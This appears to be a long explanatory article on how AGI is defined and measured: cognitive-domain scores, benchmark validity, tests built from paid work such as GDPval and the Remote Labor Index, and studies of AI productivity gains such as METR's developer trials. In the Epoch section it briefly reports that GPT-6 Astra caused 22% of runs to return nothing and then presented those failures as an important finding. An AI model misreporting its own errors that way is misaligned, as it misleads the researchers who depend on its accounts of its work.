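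ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and it does not say that Astra has it. The games in ARC-AGI-3 have fixed rules and clear endings, unlike most of life. Lukas Donkers, who helped to build them, had explained earlier in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that while the test was unsolved, one could be confident that AGI did not exist, but that solving it would not show that AGI did exist. Models have now solved ARC-AGI-3, so it can no longer settle the question either way. ARC checks whether a system can learn something in a single sitting. *Continual-ARC* (2026) suggests stringing tasks together to test whether the system retains a skill and whether that skill helps with similar tasks.

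### Ten domains and a percentage

*A Definition of AGI* takes a more familiar approach, based on the tests psychologists give people. Its 33 authors include Marcus, Tegmark and Schmidt, who disagree on many other questions. Hendrycks and colleagues start from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed from a century of test results. They divide these abilities into ten domains worth 10% each, and a system that scores 100% counts as AGI.

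Each domain breaks down into smaller abilities with their own points. In reading and writing, for example, recognizing letters and words is worth 1%, while comprehension, writing and correct usage are worth 3% each. A tester might ask a model to find the typos in a sentence and award full, partial or no credit.

| Domain (10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
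| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

The scores in each row are more useful than the total. Both models scored zero for storing new memories, which includes recalling what somebody told them yesterday or keeping to a format agreed earlier in the week. An employer deciding whether to give a model a long-running job would want to know that, and could not learn it from a total of 57%.

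A single percentage can also mislead near the top. A system with perfect marks in nine domains and no ability to store memories would score 90%, which sounds close to AGI, although by the definition it lacks something every educated adult has. Domain scores are also capped. GPT-5 already has all ten points for mathematics, so a later model that is far better at it could not score higher.

These figures are now out of date. In August 2026 the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and none of the models that later excelled at ARC-AGI-3. One reason may be that the definition is a long list of tasks that people assess by hand, using the best evaluations available at the time. This makes it harder for developers to train for the test, but updating the score takes work, and two careful testers could award different marks.

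### From levels of AGI to cognitive profiles

Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI*, which Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues published in 2023, has no total. It places a system by how well it performs and by whether it is narrow or general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel summarize the levels in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025):

| Level | Performance required |
|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better |
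| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone |

AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, counts as a narrow virtuoso. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) includes a version of the table that lists ChatGPT, Llama 2 and Gemini as "Emerging AGI" and Expert AGI as not yet achieved. Each system therefore gets two labels, which is more informative than a yes or no. But a general system has to reach its percentile across most tasks, so someone has to choose the tasks and find skilled adults to do them for comparison.

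The narrow-or-general choice also treats generality as all or nothing. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) recounts that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticized it for this and proposed five degrees of generality, based on how many kinds of task a system has mastered. A program that can handle tax, accounting and contract law is broader than AlphaGo, even if it can't do much else.

In March 2026 Google DeepMind published a more detailed plan, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). It lists ten mental faculties, including attention, learning, reasoning and social cognition. For each faculty, it proposes giving a system a variety of tasks, giving a large sample of people the same tasks under the same conditions, and plotting where the system falls in the human range. The result would be a profile of ten percentiles. Legg, who had once tried to define intelligence in a single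 formula, is a co-author.

To address complaints about earlier tests, Burnell and colleagues want tasks that developers have not seen, independent auditors, and a stated margin of uncertainty for each result. They also compare systems with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, whereas the old scale used skilled adults. A system at the 50th percentile on the new scale might therefore fall well short of "Competent" on the old one.

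Burnell and colleagues write that a system above the median in all ten faculties can match at least half the people in the sample. This is true for each faculty separately, but few people are above the median in all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be. They are surely related to some extent, so the real share would be higher, but such a system would still have a more even profile than most people do.

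The framework has not yet produced results. The profiles in the paper describe imaginary systems, and Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the existing tests for learning, attention, social cognition and metacognition (a system's knowledge of its own thinking). When Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced the framework on Google's blog, they also launched a public hackathon to build the missing tests. Burnell and colleagues would test a system together with its built-in tools, and they acknowledge the awkward result that better tools make the same model count as more intelligent. They also insist that a good profile is no substitute for testing a system in the job a company wants it to do.

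### One claim, several verdicts

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* presents DAF-AGI, a framework for judging definitions of AGI. J. E. Aguilera Briones built it because a claim to have reached AGI depends on who sets the test. He grouped well-known definitions by what they count as an achievement and applied each group to the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks.

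| What the definition counts | Verdict on the claim |
|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | Passes |
| Position in a scheme of capabilities | Fails |
| Profile on tests of human mental abilities | Fails |
| Efficiency at learning new skills | Fails |
| Replacement of human work | Undecided without evidence about jobs |
| Nothing, because the term is unsuited to a yes or no | No verdict |

The claim is appealing largely because it combines an easy standard with an impressive name. The phrase "many cognitive tasks" lets the speaker pick the tasks a model is good at. "A well-educated adult" recalls Hendrycks and colleagues' standard, which also requires a model to remember a conversation from the day before.

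The verdicts rest on evidence from 2024 and 2025, when low scores on ARC-AGI-2 were a good reason to reject the claim on grounds of learning efficiency. GPT-6.2 has since scored 95.8%, so anyone who still rejects the claim on those grounds needs a different reason, such as the cost of the runs or the narrowness of the games. Aguilera Briones also chose the definitions, sorted them and did all the scoring himself, and he says others need to repeat the exercise before the framework can be called validated. Someone who grouped the definitions differently might get a different table. The basic point does not depend on his scoring, though, because a system can do many tasks well and still learn slowly or forget everything by the next day.

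### Do benchmarks measure what they are named after?

All these schemes depend on individual tests, and most of the tests that developers report are benchmarks with names like "reasoning" or "knowledge". Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed how well researchers had justified such names. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 and found 2,189 that mentioned both benchmarks and language models. A language model narrowed these to 522, which 29 experts read, keeping 445 that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark.

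About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, covering ideas such as harmlessness that have many possible meanings or no clear one. Fewer than a tenth of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% of the papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing models, so in most cases a reader could not tell whether a two-point lead was due to chance. Just over half of the papers offered some evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

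Small choices can undermine a benchmark without anyone noticing. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators and so uses numbers that are easy to work with by hand. Even if a benchmark built from AIME questions is called a test of mathematical reasoning, it would not show that a model makes mistakes with larger numbers.

The review covers conference papers up to 2024, so it leaves out many of the tests companies now rely on. Judging a benchmark's validity also takes some interpretation. When two reviewers independently assessed the same 46 papers, their agreement score averaged 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The broad pattern in the review's findings is more reliable than any single percentage.

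Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, looked at the models' answers instead of the papers. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. Two benchmarks that both measure reasoning should rank models in much the same order, and should agree less with a benchmark of something else. But benchmarks of different abilities often agreed about as well as benchmarks of the same ability. Among safety benchmarks, even those with the same label often disagreed. BBQ, a widely reported test of social bias, ranked models more like the reasoning tests than like other tests of bias.

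Reasoning and knowledge could still be separate abilities. A developer who trains a larger model on more data may improve both at once, which would make the rankings agree. Psychologists have long had the same argument about people. Those who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and some researchers attribute this to a single underlying ability, known as *g*. Critics reply that other causes could produce the same pattern, as Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out. Still, anyone who reports ten separate scores ought to show that they measure ten separate things. If two of the domains in a total such as GPT-5's 57% draw on the same ability, that ability gets 20% of the weight.

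### Who decides which abilities count?

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that no definition of intelligence can be purely technical. They call intelligence a "thick" concept, a philosophical term for one that both describes and evaluates, as "healthy" does. Calling behaviour intelligent partly expresses approval of it, so whoever designs a test has to decide which kinds of behaviour deserve approval.

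Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, leave out physical skill because they want to measure the mind, and Morris and colleagues leave it out too. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed a test that is almost entirely physical, in which a machine has to go into an unfamiliar American home and make a cup of coffee. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues regard favouring mental over physical work as a value judgement that affects what researchers go on to build. Tests made up of paid tasks involve a similar judgement about unpaid work.

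Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), a group that includes the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, object to using people as the standard at all. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, they argue that humans seem general to themselves only because they don't notice what they can't do. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but ordinary software beats him easily. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that the brain is general in the sense that it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains never have enough of any of these, which seems right, although the same is true of every machine.

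Their alternative is a system that can learn to exceed humans at "anything important that we can do" and to do things humans can't. Its advantage is that one can measure how quickly a system learns. But somebody must still make a value judgement about what counts as "important".

Defenders of measurement can accept all this and still want a definition, because people can inspect and dispute a choice once it is stated. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues largely agree. They do not consider values in a definition a flaw, and they want designers to be open about them. Legg and Hutter's formula shows why openness helps. The mathematics made it look neutral, but because they had written it out in full, Leike and Hutter could prove how much depended on the choice of language.

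Anyone can do the same with the domain scores of Hendrycks and colleagues, using simple arithmetic. A reader who thinks long-term memory storage is unimportant can drop it, which raises GPT-5's score from 57% to 63% without any change in the model's answers. A reader who thinks it is the key to holding down a job might give it 30% of the weight and split the rest equally among the other nine domains, which lowers the score to 44%.

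Aguilera Briones would also ask who wrote a definition, who gains if a system passes, who checks the result and who may change the rules. If a company gains from the verdict, someone else should check it. Openness also helps only with what somebody has measured. Changing the weights on the ten domains will not show a reader whether GPT-5 could control a robot well enough to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen.

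## Tests built from paid work

A tester can give an AI system work that people do for pay, without needing a theory of intelligence or having to choose which mental abilities to test. Wages are evidence that somebody wants the work done, and a professional in the field can usually tell whether the result is good enough. The tester also doesn't have to wait for the system's effects to appear in company profits or economic growth.

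Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, proposed in *AI Magazine* in 2005 to replace the Turing test with an "employment test", in which programs would have to do the jobs that people ordinarily do. Progress would be the fraction of those jobs that machines could perform acceptably. The sample jobs in a lecture by Nilsson include receptionist, financial examiner, computer programmer and housekeeping cleaner, so a program that could only produce documents could do only some of them. *What is AGI?* (2013), from MIRI, a research institute that studies the risks of advanced AI, treats the employment test as more demanding than either Wozniak's coffee test or Goertzel's suggestion that a robot should enrol at a university and earn a degree.

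Running Nilsson's test in full would mean putting machines into hundreds of occupations for long enough to judge them. Two papers from October 2025 describe tests that use samples of paid work instead. Both tests included three of the same models. The best AI models looked almost as good as experienced professionals in OpenAI's GDPval, but the best AI agent failed at 97.5% of projects in the Remote Labor Index.

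### GDPval

OpenAI chose the occupations for *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) by starting with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, it took the mostly digital occupations with the largest total wages. GPT-4o labeled each of an occupation's tasks as digital or not, and the occupation qualified if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, weighted by relevance, importance and frequency. This produced 44 occupations, whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year.

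People who had worked in those occupations for at least four years, and for 14 on average, then wrote the tasks from their own work. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a professional's finished work. The files include spreadsheets, slide decks, design drawings and customer support conversations. An average task takes a professional about seven hours, and the longest take weeks. Each task went through about five rounds of human review.

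The full set has 1,320 tasks, at least 30 for each occupation. OpenAI published a subset of 220, five for each occupation, and the scores at release came from that subset. An expert from the same occupation grades the work by reading the request and ranking two or more unlabelled deliverables, which takes over an hour on average. A model's score is the share of comparisons in which the expert thinks its work is better than the human's (a win) or as good (a tie). Each model had 1,980 comparisons, because it attempted each task three times and three graders judged each attempt.

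Claude Opus 4.1 ranked first among the seven models, winning or tying 47.6% of the time. It did best on appearance, such as slide layout, while GPT-5 did best on accuracy, such as following instructions and getting calculations right. Presentation evidently mattered to the graders. A prompt that told GPT-5 to check its work thoroughly, including the layout of its files, raised its win rate by five percentage points.

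Graders could sometimes have guessed which model produced a piece of work, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Pairs of experts agreed only 71% of the time, so any single verdict is unreliable. Averaging over 1,980 comparisons removes much of that noise, but it would not remove a bias that all the experts shared, such as a preference for tidy slides.

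A model that loses most comparisons can still save an employer time. Patwardhan and colleagues consider an expert who tries the model first, checks the result, and does the job by hand if it isn't good enough. If the expert lets the model try only once, the sum is roughly:

expected time = checking time + (1 − success rate) × time to do the job unaided

If a job takes an expert seven hours and checking the model's work takes one, a 47.6% success rate, counting wins and ties as successes, cuts the expected time to about 4.7 hours. Trying the model first saves time at any success rate above one in seven. Both figures assume that the expert spots every bad result.

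### The Remote Labor Index

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group, and Scale AI, which supplies data for training and testing AI, bought samples of work that freelancers had already done (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Remote Labor Index*). They recruited 358 freelancers through Upwork, an online marketplace, and paid them an average of $41 per project. After discarding many of the projects and adding some from other sources, they had 240, including video games, product designs, architectural plans and data analysis.

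Each project has a brief, the input files and the work the professional delivered. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few took over 100 hours or cost over $10,000, which pulls the averages up to 28.9 hours and $633.

An AI agent receives the brief and the files and must complete the whole job. Three evaluators then compare its work with the professional's, and the majority decides whether it passes. The agent's work must satisfy the brief as well as the professional's does, and a "reasonable client" would have to accept it as the commissioned work. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could meet every item and still fall short of professional standards.

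The share of projects that pass is the automation rate. Mazeika and colleagues also added up what the freelancers had charged for those projects:

| Agent, October 2025 | Automation rate | Value of completed projects (maximum $143,991) |
|---|---|---|
| Manus | 2.5% | $1,720 |
| Grok 4 | 2.1% | $858 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.1% | $1,280 |
| GPT-5 | 1.7% | $1,180 |
| ChatGPT agent | 1.3% | $520 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.8% | $210 |

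Manus completed 2.5% of the projects but only 1.2% of the work by value, because the projects it completed paid less than average. The agents succeeded mostly at audio editing, image generation, report writing and code for interactive charts. Many of their failures were basic. About 18% of deliverables had corrupted files and 36% were incomplete, including an eight-second video for a client who wanted eight minutes. In other projects, a house looked different from one 3D view to the next.

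A pass-or-fail score this close to zero doesn't show partial progress, so Mazeika and colleagues also had evaluators compare the work of two agents side by side and choose which came closer to an acceptable result. Newer models generally beat older ones, even on projects that neither could finish.

### Why the same models looked so different

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both tested GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the choice of models explains little of the gap. The grading rules also differ less than they seem to. A tie in GDPval means that an expert thought the model's work was as good as a professional's, and the Remote Labor Index requires that too. It also requires that a client would accept the work, but this matters mainly when the professional's own work was poor.

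Length probably explains some of the gap. If an agent got each hour of work right 90% of the time, and a single bad hour ruined the job, it would complete 48% of seven-hour jobs but only 5% of 29-hour jobs, which is close to what the two tests found. But half the projects in the Remote Labor Index took 11.5 hours or less. The same agent would complete about 30% of 11.5-hour jobs, so length alone can't account for a score of 2.5%.

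The kind of work matters more. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval as covering tasks that many professions share, such as writing, web searches and administration. The projects in their own test include much more design, audio and video, which require an agent to look at or listen to what it has made and then fix it. They found that many agents failed because they couldn't check their work this way. For example, a model may be able to write a good memo about a building but not produce consistent drawings of it.

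The software around a model also affected the results. GPT-5 passed 1.7% of the projects when it worked through typed commands and 0.8% when it operated a computer through the screen. Disagreement between graders is a less likely explanation. Evaluators for the Remote Labor Index agreed 94.4% of the time, although agreement is easy when nearly every project fails. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as agents improve.

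GDPval leaves out mainly physical occupations, and the Remote Labor Index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work, so neither percentage is the share of jobs that AI could take over. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) object to choosing work by its share of GDP. They want to test the fields where the most advanced models will matter most, so the 206 tasks in their benchmark cover areas such as chip design and quantitative trading but not government or real estate. This is a sensible way to compare expensive new models, but it is less useful for learning how AI will affect a typical office.

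The release scores are also about a year old, and both belong to models their makers have since replaced. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported other tests of professional work instead of GDPval. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench, where the company's previous model scored 18.1%. These figures show rapid improvement, but comparing either with the earlier 47.6% would not measure progress since 2025, because the tasks and grading are different.

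### Newer models on an employer's own tasks

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested newer models on its own staff's work. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes an October round with six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The models had to gather context and use tools, as an employee would. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) defines the score as the share of requirements the work meets, using the same list Epoch would apply to an employee. A score of 100% means Epoch would be happy to hand the task over to the model.

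Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first in October with 65%. Epoch published results for their successors in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores.

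A model that meets 82% of requirements on average could still fail every task by missing at least one requirement in each. If a task had ten requirements and the model had an independent 82% chance of meeting each, it would meet all ten about 14% of the time. Real requirements also vary in difficulty. Hong and colleagues found that models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit so low that 22% of runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

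No model has passed, partly because of how Epoch selects its tasks. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. A test that drops tasks as models master them will always consist mostly of tasks that models fail. Epoch is also a single employer with unusual work and high standards. Hong notes that two Claude models did reach the level Epoch expects of a contractor when they analyzed a data center.

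OpenAI reported what looks like a much better result in the same month. According to the November instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), in October agents working without help completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

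OpenAI's researchers chose which tasks to give agents, and the mix changed between March and October. This could have raised the success rate even if the agents hadn't improved. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of training-run monitoring tasks and failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model. If those rates stayed fixed, a team that gave agents one monitoring task for every nine coding tasks would record a success rate of about 30%. Switching to four monitoring tasks for every six coding tasks would raise the rate to about 47%. Agents probably did improve over those seven months, as OpenAI released stronger models, but the doubled success rate doesn't measure how much.

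OpenAI had explained its methods in more detail in September, in an earlier instalment of *Research acceleration* (2026). An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. If 30 tasks in 100 were uncertain, a reported success rate of 46% could mean that anywhere from 32% to 62% of all the tasks had succeeded. The September report also found that people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

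OpenAI's 46% and Epoch's lack of passes are compatible. OpenAI counted whether agents did what a researcher had asked, on tasks the researcher thought worth delegating. Epoch chose the tasks in advance and asked for work good enough to use without changes. An agent that finds a bug for a researcher succeeds by OpenAI's measure, even if it could not draft a research article that Epoch would publish.

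### From a finished task to a job

Tests like GDPval give the system complete instructions. In an office, people often have to work out what the task is, and Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse when given less context. The briefs in the Remote Labor Index came from the freelancers who had done the work and so already knew what it required. Mazeika and colleagues also excluded projects that involved talking to the client or working in a team, such as tutoring and project management.

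In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) defines AGI for his purposes as AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks "you can do with a computer". He considers Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI by that standard, but adds that the definition excludes most actual jobs, because they involve more than using a computer. A receptionist who answers emails, for example, also has to deal with visitors.

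In both GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, nobody has to act on the finished work. Evaluators for the Remote Labor Index spent an average of 11.4 minutes on each project. A real client might build a house from a set of plans, but a structural mistake that the evaluators missed would not lower the agent's score. The tests can also be too harsh, since a client who likes a logo but not its colour will usually ask for another version, but the agent gets only one attempt. OpenAI's research tasks are an exception, because the researchers wanted the results for their own work and could step in.

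Mazeika and colleagues do include prices, in a measure they call autoflation. It estimates how much cheaper the whole set of projects becomes if clients use AI wherever it can do an acceptable job for less:

saving = 1 − (total of the cheapest acceptable price for each project ÷ total of the human prices)

Suppose freelancers charge $100, $200 and $700 for three projects, and an agent can complete only the first, for $10. Using the agent for that project lowers the total from $1,000 to $910, a saving of 9%. The formula leaves out what the client spends on failed attempts at the other two projects and on finding out that they failed. When agents fail at more than 97% of projects, those costs could easily exceed the saving.

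None of these calculations requires a buyer to make a choice. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI surveyed 101 people, and the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months' access to the best agents, but nobody had to make that trade. Kan and colleagues argue that outside the AI companies, many tasks already aren't worth the price of Fable 5.2, however well it does them.

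Even a system that fails these tests may be useful. Ernest Davis, who worked with Marcus on tests of AGI, has also written about measuring AI for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. He points out that a new technology often changes a whole process instead of doing what people did before, so comparing it with a person may not help predict its usefulness. People may also ignore a system that does well on the tests. Nobody could have predicted from a test of the Taobao assistant's drafts how seldom agents would use them.

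## How efficiency gains are measured

An efficiency gain is more output from the same input, or the same output from less input. Companies that sell or use AI often report it as a single percentage, such as "40% more efficient". This figure is an outcome measure, unlike a score on a test built from paid work. Whoever calculates it must choose what to count as output, estimate what would have happened without AI, measure time and quality, and decide which costs to subtract.

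### Where a figure like 40% comes from

Suppose a firm's analysts write 10 market reports a week in 40 hours of work. After the firm gives them an AI assistant, they write 14 in the same time. Output per hour has risen by 40%, while the time per report has fallen by 29%, from 4 hours to about 2 hours 51 minutes. The firm could truthfully advertise either number. A tool that cut the time per report by 40% would raise output per hour by 67%.

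Suppose the firm has a second branch with no assistant, where output rose from 10 reports to 11 over the same months because business picked up. The first branch would probably have reached 11 without the assistant. A senior colleague also spends an extra half-hour checking each report written with AI, which adds seven hours a week. Staff cost $50 an hour and the assistant costs $15 per report.

| Measure | Without AI | With AI | Gain |
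|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly reports, compared with the past | 10 | 14 | 40% |
| Weekly reports, compared with the other branch | 11 | 14 | 27% |
| Reports per hour, including checking | 0.275 | 0.298 | 8% |
| Cost per report, including checking and the AI | $182 | $183 | None |

All of this assumes that the reports are as good as before. If clients find the new ones vaguer, the firm has lost quality that the table doesn't measure. The last row could also be too pessimistic, because clients may pay more for a report that arrives sooner.

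### Four ways to estimate the counterfactual

The weakest method is to ask people how much time AI saves them. It is cheap and works for almost any job, but people have to imagine how long the work would have taken without AI. A before-and-after comparison uses records instead of memory, but it mixes the effect of AI with the effects of everything else that changed in the meantime, including busier seasons, new staff and managers starting to track output.

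A staggered rollout, in which people start using a tool at different times, is better because researchers can compare each person's change with the change among colleagues whose use of AI stayed the same. If an analyst goes from 10 reports to 15 while those colleagues go from 10 to 12, the estimated effect is 1.5 ÷ 1.2 = 1.25, or a gain of 25%. This comparison removes the effect of whatever affected everybody, but not the effect of an analyst's own decision to start working evenings in the month she adopted the tool.

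A randomized trial deals with that problem by randomly choosing who uses AI, as Alibaba did with its customer service agents, or which tasks people may use it for. It is the strongest of the four designs, but its result is specific to the people and work studied and the tools available at the time. It also requires people to accept their random assignments, which has become harder to arrange.

### METR's trial of experienced developers

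One trial shows how much results from the weakest and strongest methods can differ. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, run by METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems. The 16 developers worked on large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse, and had an average of five years' experience on them. They supplied 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, which took about two hours each. The researchers randomly assigned each task to be done with or without access to AI. When developers could use AI, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

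| Estimate | Change in time per task with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% |
| Forecast by machine learning experts | −38% |
| Forecast by the developers | −24% |
| Developers' belief afterwards | −20% |
| Measured effect | +19% |

AI made the developers slower, but they finished the study thinking it had made them faster. Their forecasts of how long each task would take correlated reasonably well with the actual times (at about 0.6), so they weren't bad at estimating in general. The developers also reported the actual times themselves, but for that they only had to say how long a task had taken, not estimate how long it would have taken otherwise.

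The result also depends on how output is measured. Developers wrote 47% more lines of code, relative to the expected length of the task, when they could use AI, so counting lines would have made the tool look successful. Becker and colleagues avoided this problem by having developers define each task before it was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. That way, nobody could improve the result by writing longer code or splitting one task into several.

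Screen recordings showed that developers using AI spent less time writing code and looking things up, but more time prompting the AI, waiting for it and reviewing its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. The projects averaged over a million lines of code, and the developers knew them well, so there was less for an assistant to add.

*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023) describes an earlier controlled trial in which programmers had to write a basic web server as fast as they could, with or without GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code. Becker and colleagues cite a 56% speed-up from that trial and point out that the model's training data probably included a lot of similar code. Both results could be right, because writing a small program from scratch has little in common with repairing a large one that other people depend on.

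### When developers won't work without AI

The 19% slowdown applies to tools from the first half of 2025 and is not a current figure. METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. In February, METR (2026) reported that AI had cut task times by 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones. The confidence intervals ran from a 38% cut to a 9% increase for the returning developers and from a 15% cut to a 9% increase for the new ones, so both results are consistent with no effect.

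METR considers even these estimates unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, though lower pay may also have contributed, since METR had cut the rate from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One said he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20.

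Leaving out such a job can greatly reduce the measured saving. If AI saves 5% of the time on nine two-hour tasks and cuts one 20-hour task to two hours, it saves about 50% of the time overall. If the developer withholds the long task, the measured saving is only 5%. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low, and that AI was likely speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but it can't say by how much.

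METR (2026) also published a survey in May in which the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents gave lower estimates for the change in the *value* of their work, with medians between 1.4 and 2 times. This may be partly because people use AI for extra tasks they wouldn't otherwise have bothered with.

Respondents also estimated that AI had raised the value of their work to 1.3 times its usual level in March 2025, when METR's first trial was recording a slowdown. The survey and the trial did not cover the same people doing the same work, so the respondents may have been right. But METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group in the survey, which METR suspects was because they remembered the first trial.

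### A company that doubled its pull requests

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity within a year by using AI. The company measured productivity by the number of merged pull requests (proposed code changes that were accepted) per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

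The company hit its target in the tenth month. In a before-and-after comparison, pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. He and colleagues used the staggered rollout to estimate that adopting AI and continuing to use it raised a developer's output to about 1.46 times its earlier level. The rest of the increase reached everyone at about the same time, whether or not they used AI themselves. It could reflect AI in some other form, such as automatic code review, or something unrelated to AI. He and colleagues conclude that the true effect is between roughly 1.5 and 2.09 times, and that they cannot narrow this range with their data.

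The developers are unlikely to have raised their pull request counts through simple cheating, such as splitting one change into two to satisfy their managers. This was a risk because of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. But the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. The share of changes that developers later reverted did not rise either. These results do not show that the extra code was worth having.

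Most of the extra work went to the people who check code. The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the load on each reviewer doubled. Humans reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21%, down from about 39%. Automated reviewers took over much of the checking. A low number of reverts is mildly reassuring about quality, but people may not revert hard-to-maintain code within a few months.

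Spending on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, also rose from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. If a developer costs the company $15,000 a month, the April spending adds just under 6% to that cost, which would lower a 46% gain to about 38%. Reviewers' extra time would lower it further.

This was also close to a best case, as He and colleagues acknowledge. The company set no limit on AI spending and had many new code repositories. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022. The estimate for older repositories was 12% and could have been due to chance, which fits METR's experience with mature projects.

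### From lines of code to downloads

Even a merged pull request is only an intermediate product, since customers use finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tracked more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, to avoid comparing adopters with people who privately used AI.

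The table shows the estimated effect of adopting three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that complete a task by themselves.

| Output | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

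A company using the same tools could report a 180% rise in coding activity, measured by commits, or a 30% rise in releases. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps had grown since mid-2025, strongly in some marketplaces and hardly at all in one. Total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, had not grown in any of them. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them, and the data do not show which. Software that companies write for their own use doesn't appear in these marketplaces.

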